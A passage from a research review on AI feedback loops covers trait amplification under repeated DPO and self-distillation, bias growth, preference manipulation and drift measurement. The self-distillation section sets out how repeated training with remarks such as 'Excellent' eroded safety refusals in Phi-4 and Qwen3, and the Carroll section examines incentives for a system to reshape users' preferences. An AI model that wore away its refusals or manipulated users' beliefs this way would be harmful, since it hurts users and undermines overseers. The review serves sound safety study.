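where p_latest is the model that wrote the chosen answers and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this ideal case restarting would not be enough. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a trait whose odds had risen by a tenth would have 2.6 times its original odds after the next restarted cycle.

The real chains behaved differently, probably because each cycle involved so little training. Most cycles made a single pass through 40 to 160 pairs. These small changes add up if the next cycle builds on them, but are lost if it starts again. The exception with the large data set fits this explanation and suggests that restarting might protect less well when each cycle trains for longer.

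### How a harmless remark wore away refusals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used self-distillation, with a short remark such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls" as the teacher's extra context. They had the model answer a harmful request with the remark in its context. They then adjusted the model so that its probability for each token without the remark moved closer to its probability with the remark. The adjusted model became the teacher for the next answer. The researchers call this version off-policy because the model writes its answers with the remark in its context. In the on-policy version, the remark comes after the model has written its answer.

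The models at first refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests in the training set. The researchers tested the trained models on other requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions. A separate model judges whether each answer complies. The table shows compliance rates for 14-billion-parameter models after off-policy training with "Excellent".

| Training prompts | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
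|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 90% | 72% |
| Harmless only, selected to cause the effect | 70% | 83% |

On-policy training with "Excellent" had a smaller effect, raising compliance to between 47% and 57%. With "I like Owls", it raised Qwen3's compliance rate to 73%. The control remark, "Do not help with my request", lowered harmful behaviour or left it about the same. Whether repeated self-distillation destroys refusals therefore depends on the remark.

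In the team's preliminary tests, random harmless prompts did not make the models unsafe on their own. Harmless prompts did so only when they had been deliberately searched for and chosen for that effect. Ordinary harmless data therefore seems less likely to make a model unsafe by accident, but traffic from real users also contains harmful requests, and five of those in a set of 20 were usually enough to do it.

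In a more realistic variant, another model played a user who gave feedback. One simulated user was enthusiastic and the other practical, and both were told to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy runs, however, the users were also told to give only positive feedback. They praised the early refusals, but they would also have praised a harmful answer, which a real user might object to.

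The headline figures are close to a worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest combined score on validation questions from two tests of harmful behaviour, after excluding checkpoints that produced broken text in more than 5% of answers. This is a sensible way to find out how far the damage can go, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point could see less of it. The damage appeared quickly in the off-policy runs with "Excellent". The selected checkpoints came after four passes through the 20 prompts for Phi-4 (80 updates of one answer each) and six for Qwen3 (120 updates).

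The compliance rate also overstates harm, because an answer can comply without being very useful. The second test, StrongREJECT, scores how harmful each answer is. After off-policy training on the selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 averaged 24% on StrongREJECT and Phi-4 averaged 21%, far below their compliance rates of 83% and 70%.

Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the change, as the models trained on harmful prompts did as well as before at school mathematics and following instructions. Larger models also changed more. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rate rose by 64 percentage points. This may be partly because the smaller models complied more often to begin with, so they had less room to get worse.

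### Why the two studies disagree

Strong effects held across a range of settings only in chains where training continued from the latest weights. A few SFT chains that restarted every cycle also changed dramatically, but small changes in the set-up usually removed the effect. Carrying the weights over is not enough by itself. Roe and colleagues found no clear amplification when they did this with document training in Qwen3-4B. In the SFT experiments on hopelessness, carrying the weights over changed which runs showed growth in the trait, but not the overall pattern.

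Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran controls that help narrow down the cause. They repeated the off-policy training with "Excellent" but kept the original model as the teacher throughout, so only the student changed. Compliance did not rise, and it fell slightly when they used plain SFT on the original teacher's answers.

These results suggest that a trait grows reliably only if the training target keeps showing more of it than the model does. In plain copying, training has nothing left to change once the new model matches the old one. A frozen teacher's remark creates a gap between teacher and student, but the student can close it. If the student then becomes the teacher, the same remark opens a new gap. DPO has a similar effect whenever the chosen answers show more of the trait than the rejected ones. Across all of these cases, the table of agreeable answers shows the trait growing when the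 target moves and levelling off when it doesn't.

The reward formula doesn't explain why compliance rose instead of falling. When the researchers added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell, so repeating any direct effect of the remark should not have reduced refusals. The researchers hypothesize that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. Earlier research found that safety training mostly affects those tokens, so many small changes could eventually remove the opening words that lead to a refusal. In Qwen3, the differences between the original and trained models were concentrated in those tokens. The researchers didn't test whether preventing these changes would preserve the refusals.

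This would also make the choice of prompts important. On a harmful request, the first few words of the response can determine whether the model refuses or writes pages of instructions. Roe and colleagues used varied questions about work, health and relationships, where a small change in the opening words has less effect on the rest of the response. The effect of prompts varied even within the self-distillation study. When Qwen3 trained on-policy with five harmful and 15 harmless prompts, its compliance fell from 31% to 14%.

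The studies also measured different kinds of change. Roe and colleagues planted a trait and asked whether it grew, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with a behaviour the developers wanted and watched it weaken. A model can lose its refusals without showing any harmful trait in the first round. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to run repeated SFT, DPO and self-distillation on the same model with the same prompts and tests.

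Traits grew most reliably in the chains where each round of training continued from the previous checkpoint, which is also how Cursor's live training works. A company that goes back to a base model for each release discards the accumulated changes in the weights, but reused answers, ratings and reward models can still carry a trait forward.

### Which habits does a chain of learners favour?

Cognitive scientists studied such chains long before language models existed. In iterated learning, each learner studies examples produced by the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Researchers first used it to model how human languages evolve. The mathematical version assumes Bayesian learners, who combine the examples d with a prior P₀(h), their initial leaning towards each hypothesis h:

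P(h | d) is proportional to P(d | h) × P₀(h).

The long-run result depends on how a learner uses these probabilities. In an invented example, people learn to write either formal or casual letters, with a prior of 60% for formal and 40% for casual. Both formal and casual writers produce a letter in their own style 80% of the time. Each learner sees two letters by the previous writer.

If learners choose a style at random in proportion to P(h | d), 60% of writers in a long chain will be formal, whatever the starting style. This is an instance of a classical result, cited in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), that such chains converge on the learners' prior.

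If learners always adopt the likelier style, the share of formal writers rises to 90%. One formal and one casual letter are equally likely to come from either kind of writer, so the prior breaks the tie in favour of formal. A formal writer therefore has a casual successor only if both letters are casual, which has a 4% chance. A casual writer has a 36% chance of a formal successor, because one formal letter is enough. The two kinds of switch balance when 90% of writers are formal. A prior of 51% would lead to the same share, because it only has to break ties.

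Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this idea to language models. They prove that if every learner starts with the same prior and adopts the most likely hypothesis, an idealised chain of learners eventually settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours over similar alternatives. Filtering what passes between learners can change the result by ruling out some hypotheses.

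The theory helps explain why traits faded in Roe and colleagues' SFT experiments. Each cycle began with the same original model, which acted as a shared prior. Before any training, that model, Qwen3-4B, scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness. A chain that drifts back towards the original model's habits should lose an implanted trait, and should lose it more slowly if each cycle passes on more examples. The experiments broadly fit both predictions. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a related effect in fine-tuned models, where passing 50,000 passages between generations slowed the growth of the models' own biases but didn't stop it.

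The theory doesn't explain why a few hopeless chains climbed from near zero to scores above 80, moving away from the prior rather than back to it. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

Ren and colleagues tested their account by having a language model invent acronyms. In each round, the model saw the examples from the previous round and wrote 20 more, while its weights stayed fixed. They expected it to favour acronyms that spell common words. The final share of such acronyms exceeded 90% when four to ten of the first 20 spelled common words, but was 44% when only two did. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that weren't common words, the share stayed between 22% and 50%, so the filter limited the model's preference but didn't remove it.

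They saw the same pattern when training changed the weights. They trained Llama-2-7B on its own answers over several rounds of DPO, with another model ranking the answers by helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer and ended up much longer than those from ordinary RLHF. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept helpfulness high, but a stronger instruction made the answers less helpful.

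### Political slant in GPT-2

Bias can also grow when a model simply imitates earlier output. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote new versions of the articles, and the next generation of the model was trained only on those. A separate classifier labelled the political slant of each version.

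GPT-2 wrote few left-leaning articles before this training, with 46.8% of its articles classed as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Training on the balanced set of real articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation trained on model-written text, then levelled off.

This result fits the idea that chains strengthen a model's existing leanings, but the way the text was generated may have contributed. The researchers used deterministic generation, which gives the same continuation every time. Taori and Hashimoto had found that searching for the most probable text amplifies habits much more than random sampling does. The classifier was accurate on human-written news but may have been less reliable on the deteriorated text from later generations.

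Controlling that deterioration didn't reliably control the slant. One remedy limited both problems when the chain began with the balanced articles, but it didn't stop the bias from growing when the chain began with only centrist articles. In the 2025 conference version, Wang and colleagues report that bias amplification persisted even when they had mitigated model collapse, and that largely separate sets of neurons were associated with the two problems. A developer who checks only whether the text is still fluent could miss a growing slant.

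### Small models and simplified training

None of these chains resembles the full process behind a commercial chatbot. Roe and colleagues got their DPO result from a model with 4 billion parameters, although their SFT experiments went up to 70 billion. They measured each trait with only 12 questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored all the answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested models from two families, none larger than 32 billion parameters. GPT-2 dates from 2019.

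Commercial training also combines far more data with several rewards and separate safety training. These could limit a trait's growth, since a reward for refusing harmful requests would directly oppose the change in the self-distillation experiments. They could also hide a slow change among many others. The increase in harm with model size is a reason for caution about larger systems, but it comes from one model family and one remark.

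The growth under DPO also depends on the assumption that users keep preferring the newest model. Its answer won in every pair, however extreme the trait had become. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users may stop preferring a model once the trait is that extreme, but their experiments did not allow preferences to change.

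## What happens when users change along with the model?

A deployed model can change what its users like, believe or expect. Their ratings then reflect both how well the model suits them and how much it has already influenced them.

Suppose 60% of users approve of a chatbot's flattering answers in January and 75% approve of the same kind of answer in June, though the answers are no better. Users may have grown used to flattery, or those who disliked it may have left. If the developer showed the answers to newcomers in June and only 60% approved, earlier versions of the chatbot probably caused the extra 15 points. Training on the June ratings would still reward the model for the full 75%, because the ratings don't show what caused the increase.

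Hardt's recursion is also less reassuring if the model changes people's tastes. In the recursion, retraining recovers a signal that doesn't depend on the model, but the data may no longer contain that signal once tastes have changed.

### Which version of a person should a model serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary RL assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function depends on a person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state. A developer must then decide which state of mind to use when scoring each action.

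In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob gives doing nothing 10 points and conspiracy theories −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives conspiracy theories 100 points and doing nothing −100. If the system then does nothing for a round, he returns to his original views. The table shows the total scores for two plans.

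| Preferences used for scoring | Never show, 2 rounds | Always show, 2 rounds | Never show, 10 rounds | Always show, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 20 | −200 | 100 | −1,000 |
| His preferences in each round | 20 | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| His final preferences | 20 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

Bob's initial preferences always favour leaving him alone, while his final preferences favour converting him, even in a single round. If each round is scored by the preferences he holds at the time, leaving him alone scores higher over two rounds, but converting him scores higher over three or more because his later approval outweighs his initial objection. Over ten rounds, converting him scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

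Recommender systems trained by RL on clicks resemble the middle row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the last row, because people judge an answer after reading it. A thumbs-up at the end of a long chat likewise comes from someone the chat may already have influenced.

Relying on initial preferences has its own problems. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences should keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Retraining on fresh feedback doesn't necessarily help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has maintained. Initial preferences can also lead people to outcomes they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. His initial preferences favour constant encouragement, his preferences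 at each moment favour none, and his final preferences favour encouragement until the last round.

Choosing the "better" preferences requires a moral judgement. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge beforehand but welcomes it once she feels energetic. Many people would approve of the nudge, but Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so a rule based only on the scores can't nudge her without also influencing him.

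Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either cause undesirable influence or make the system too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows influence only if every version of the person prefers the result to inaction, and it rules out any action in both Bob's case and Diana's. Making the system consider only the next response isn't a complete solution either, because clickbait can get a click now and lose the user's trust later.

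Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if Bob's scores are right, concluding that converting him is best over ten rounds assumes that a point means the same to him before and after his conversion. The scores are invented, and the analysis assumes that the system knows how preferences change. The analysis identifies incentives to influence people, but can't show how often training produces a system that acts on them.

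### People can learn a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, 50 participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 judgements chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

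The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels and switched 3% of them towards "sad", its bias stayed at three percentage points. When they used random labels with the same slight bias towards "sad", it chose "more sad" every time. Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors works the same way.

Another 50 people then worked alongside the biased classifier. They judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Their first judgements, made before they saw that answer, became steadily more biased. They chose "more sad" 51% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61% in the last. Across all six blocks, the average was 56.3%, compared with 49.9% before they worked with the classifier. This is a standardised effect of 0.84, which is large by convention.

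A chain made up only of people showed no such growth. Participants who saw other people's answers chose "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both the answers and their label mattered. People who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person chose "more sad" 55% of the time in the last block, as did people who saw human answers labelled as AI.

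In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots travelled to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points on average. Working with it raised participants' own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an effect size of 0.28. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the average overestimate reached 5.0 points. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so learning from a system can also improve judgement. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal.

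The researchers also used a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, which produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. People chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, both before and after briefly viewing these pictures. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups had an effect size of 0.46.

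Glickman and Sharot measured influence in both directions, but not whether it grows over repeated cycles, because they didn't train another classifier on the judgements of people the first one had influenced. They also don't know how long the changes last. People may also be easier to sway about briefly seen faces than about subjects on which they hold firm views. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials in Britain in which instructing chatbots to be sycophantic or persuasive did not change how participants formed beliefs, compared with standard chatbots.

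### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if a whole population learned from a model that was learning from them. They fear lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They hypothesize that this feedback loop eventually leads people to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

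Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. Each keeps making new measurements with random errors. The system also learns from the users' beliefs, and the users learn from its summary. They treat that summary as independent evidence, although part of it came from them, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means taking a belief at its full stated confidence. The group almost surely fails to reach the truth if

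(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the amount of confidence that remains from one unit after a round trip. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, one unit of confidence from each user gives the system 100 × 0.11 = 11 units, and the system returns 11 × 0.11 = 1.21 to each user. After ten round trips, the original unit has grown to 6.7 without any new evidence. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh this growth, and early errors become permanent. With both weights at 0.09, only 0.81 returns on the first trip and 0.12 remains after ten, so new evidence can correct early errors.

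Small weights can meet the condition in a large population, but only if they stay fixed as the population grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member less weight in a larger group. If the system simply averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, so users would have to trust the system's belief more than their own. The theorem shows one way false confidence can grow, but the real values of the two weights are unknown.

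The team also simulated the cycle in words. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people with views on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and an authority that read all their views and issued a summary. The simulated people believed the authority had expertise, and revised their opinions after consulting it. On one topic, the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps and ended almost entirely at one extreme after 200 rounds. Opinions on all four topics ended near an extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

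Nobody in the simulation received new outside evidence, and the authority knew nothing about the topic beyond the group's opinions. One language model played every part, so its biases could have influenced the opinions the group settled on. The simulation shows that such a group can lose its diversity of opinion, but real people may respond differently.

### What the usage data show

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related those concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts connected with morality, politics or religion.

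Diversity fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. The researchers looked for sudden changes in these trends when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Results on other measures were broadly similar, though some were unclear for the latest GPT-3.5 version.

Another analysis tracked the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other differences. All six diversity measures showed a decline after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

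These patterns don't establish that the models changed anyone's beliefs, because the range of subjects a person asks about can narrow or stay the same whether or not their beliefs change. A new version may also attract different requests because it is better at particular tasks. A sudden change at the switch makes gradual outside trends a less likely explanation, but the researchers caution that other influences that vary over time can still distort this method's results.

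The data also don't track how users' conversations affect later models. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so Qiu and colleagues assume that they resemble ChatGPT use in general. A version switch changes many things besides the human training data, and the researchers say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. Their results are consistent with a feedback loop, but testing for one would require randomly assigning people to different versions and following their beliefs over time.

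### Political audiences and separate models

A population that learns from one model may converge, but people may move apart if they choose different models, each of which learns from its own users. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this possibility the "centrifugal alignment spiral" in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. The spiral requires political identity to affect which model people choose, feedback to push the models apart, and the resulting differences to affect later choices.

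A companion experiment with 1,884 people in the United States provides evidence for the first step. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems, then chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid task. In 71% of cases, people returned to a model they had previously preferred.

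To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback about 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed widely. For each question, a model wrote eight answers and 50 simulated users judged them. The team used DPO to train one copy on feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a 90% Republican audience. They repeated the experiment five times with each of three models and tested every pair on 160 new questions.

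| Model | New questions on which the pair chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |

In all 15 runs, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than its partner's answers. This consistency is stronger evidence than the percentages, because two models trained on the same kind of feedback would also differ somewhat by chance, and the main experiment had no such pair for comparison.

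Some of the change extended to new subjects. The Qwen pair still disagreed on about 34–40% of questions in a policy area that had been entirely removed from the training data, depending on the wording of the prompt. Mistral's political shift carried over mainly to economic and welfare questions, and GPT-OSS gave mixed results.

The feedback was deliberately more one-sided than real opinion. Every simulated Democrat or Republican preferred the available answer that was most popular in their party. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favoured answer A over answer B, 58% of a real audience that was 90% Democratic would favour A, compared with 90% of the simulated audience. The results also depended on the intensity of training. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral pairs disagreed on only 3.1% and 3.8% of new questions.

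### Pooling the feedback

The researchers tested a remedy on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

If that population were evenly divided, taking half of the feedback from it would turn a 90/10 audience into a 70/30 one. Even with full pooling, the two copies received separate random samples, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much they differ without political sorting.

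The team ran each condition only once, so the exact benefit of each step is uncertain. In a companion test of feedback volume, disagreement rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The 20-user condition differed from the unpooled condition in the table only in its random seed, yet disagreement was 26.9% in the former and 31.9% in the latter. The overall fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much larger than that five-point difference.

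### Simulating the spiral

No experiment has followed this process through repeated rounds of choice and training, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it. Their agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals following simple rules, has 5,000 users and four AI models on a political scale from −1 to 1. The users form a left-leaning and a right-leaning group, while the AI models start close to the centre. In each of 100 rounds, users tend to choose a model near their own position. Each AI model then moves according to

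z_{t+1} = z_t + η × (f_t − z_t) − λ × z_t,

where z is its position and f the average position expressed in its users' feedback. Here η is its responsiveness to that feedback, and λ is the strength of a pull back to the centre.

Whether small differences grow depends mainly on α, which measures how strongly political closeness affects users' choices. In the standard simulation, users are on average about 0.41 from the centre. While the AI models are still close together, one that sits a distance z to the right of the others attracts an audience whose average position is about 0.41 × α × z. Putting this into the equation gives an approximate condition for growth:

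0.41 × α > 1 + λ/η.

With the standard values η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, small differences grow into lasting ones when α exceeds about 2.9, as it does in the standard simulation (α = 4). Raising λ to 0.05 increases the threshold to about 4.9, which explains why a stronger pull to the centre suppressed the spiral.

The experiment on people doesn't settle whether a realistic α is above or below the threshold. The same gap in choices could mean that people react strongly to slight political differences or weakly to larger ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore calculated α under two assumptions about how different the models seemed. The smaller choice gap gave values of 1.0 and 2.1, and the larger one gave 2.0 and 4.0. Only 4.0 exceeds the threshold of 2.9. However, people's tendency to return to a familiar model, which the standard simulation leaves out, could help push a borderline case over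 the threshold.

As a check, the researchers let users choose as before but randomly reassigned their feedback among the AI models. The differences largely disappeared, as they also did when every model learned from the same pooled feedback. Political sorting therefore makes the simulated models diverge only if each model learns from its own audience.

| Step in the spiral | State of the evidence |
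|---|---|
| Political identity predicts which model people choose | Measured among people choosing between four existing systems |
| Partisan feedback changes a model's answers | Measured in small open models, using simulated feedback |
| People notice the new differences and choose accordingly | Assumed in the simulation |
| Repeated rounds widen the gap | Simulated |
| Commercial models move apart in this way | Not observed |

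Testing the third step would require letting people choose between the copies trained on Democratic feedback and those trained on Republican feedback, with no brand names shown. Testing the last step would require access to companies' feedback data and a record of how they use it.

### One model with different answers

Political differences could also develop inside a single model. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%. Each result comes from one training run. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) links measured political bias to models' related tendency to adapt their answers to the person they infer is asking.

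Such a model might keep people of both parties on one system, with less pressure for separate systems to diverge. But each group would still get answers that suit it, and the difference would be harder to notice than one between two rival products.

Pooling feedback inside one company also can't prevent a split between companies with different audiences. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits, but companies have commercial reasons to protect their data and please their existing users. A shared pool needs rules about whom to include and how to treat minority views, and those rules determine which political position the pooled feedback pulls every model towards.

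## How can behavioural drift be measured across versions?

Törnberg and colleagues detected that two models had diverged by giving both the same new questions. Measuring drift between versions of one model works the same way, but the changes are often smaller. The tester chooses a trait, fixes the prompts and the judge that scores the answers, measures how much an unchanged model varies from run to run, and only then compares versions.

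### Choosing the trait

An early and widely reported comparison shows how much measured drift can depend on how answers are scored. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to solve 50 easy programming problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

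The study's first version didn't include that second check, and many readers took it to show that GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that those readers had confused capability, which is what a model can do, with behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They also noticed that a test of recognising prime numbers contained only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent loss of skill was a change in the model's usual guess.

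Chen and colleagues' revised test has equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites may explain why this result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, many of which are even and therefore easy to recognise.

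Averages can also hide changes that partly cancel out. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed. Zou told *Scientific American* ("Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time") that it is very hard to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse. A narrower question, such as how often a model endorses a user's false claim, is easier to answer. The tester also needs a written rule for borderline answers and must keep the system prompt and other settings the same for every version.

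### How much does an unchanged model vary?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times with GPT-4o mini, running on OpenAI's servers, and Llama 3.1 8B, running locally. Even at a temperature of 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next token, the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama, or about seven and three different answers in 30 runs. Slightly rewording the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a different answer.

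Nicholson counted any change of wording, and a model can reword a refusal while still refusing, so these figures are weak evidence about traits. To find the noise floor for a trait, the tester has to run the same version twice and compare its trait scores. Chen and colleagues did something similar with an opinion survey. Between runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version of GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% changed between the two versions. Most of the difference between versions was therefore not random variation.

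### How many responses does a comparison need?

Suppose a trait appears in a share p₁ of the old version's responses and p₂ of the new version's. The number of independent responses needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction. The figure 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To tell a 5% rate from a 6% rate, the tester needs

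7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564)/0.01² ≈ 8,150 responses per version.

To tell 5% from 10%, about 430 are enough, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

Repeating a few prompts many times doesn't solve the problem, because answers to similar prompts tend to resemble each other. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that using several paraphrases of each question could triple the variance of a comparison. At worst, this would raise the number of responses needed from 8,150 to about 24,500. Giving both versions the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt reduces the variance, because it removes differences caused only by the choice of questions.

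### Comparing with a fixed reference

Comparing each release only with the one before it can miss gradual drift, even if every comparison is accurate. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and each of the next ten releases raises that share by one percentage point. If the developer's alarm goes off only when the share rises by two points or more between consecutive releases, it will never go off, although the tenth release flatters users in 15% of its answers.

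If the developer also compares every release with the original version, the second release reaches the two-point limit. Later comparisons with the original also need far fewer responses, since about 140 per version are enough to tell 5% from 15%. Comparing each release with its predecessor still helps to find which release introduced a sudden change.

The reference model must stay unchanged, but it doesn't have to be good. Comparing later versions with it measures how far they have moved, but doesn't reveal faults they have had from the start. A product name can't serve as a reference, because the model behind it may change. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

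Developers can keep old versions of a model, but outsiders may lose access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI maintained dated versions for only a few months. A tester who stores the original answers can at least score them again later, which matters when the judge changes.

### When the judge changes

The judge is often another language model, and developers replace judges too. If the old judge labels 5% of a model's answers as flattering and the new one labels 7% of the same answers that way, the trait score rises by two percentage points although the model hasn't changed. A new judge that labels fewer answers as flattering can hide a real increase.

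Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three LLM judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge scored them about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the old one. The new Gemma judge gave weak proposals lower scores and strong ones higher scores than its predecessor did, so its average changed little. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores almost useless for detecting change, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal.

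Newer judges weren't consistently stricter, although GPT-5.5 scored more strictly than GPT-5.4. They also weren't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successively larger Qwen judges and successive releases from MiniMax. Only the step from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to the 4-billion-parameter one brought a robust gain.

Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge with about 200 scores on a fixed set of examples. If the new judge gives most examples the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples in a different order from the old judge, the developer should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If only the average score changes, an adjustment may be enough. Zhang and Yang settled the exact thresholds after seeing part of their data, but the thresholds gave sensible results for two later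 pairs of judges.

Scoring both versions with one judge avoids most of these problems. Kaplan argues that the judge's errors then cancel out, but they do so only in part. Suppose a judge catches a share c of flattering answers and wrongly flags a share w of the others. If the true rate of flattery is q, the measured rate is

c × q + w × (1 − q),

so

measured change = (c − w) × true change.

The errors make real drift look smaller, but they don't create drift where there is none. In one check, Kaplan's judge of medical advice caught 77% of harmful answers and flagged none of the correct ones. With that judge, a ten-point rise in harmful answers would appear as 7.7 points. The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both versions, which may not be true if the new version flatters users more subtly.

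### Testing an instrument on known drift

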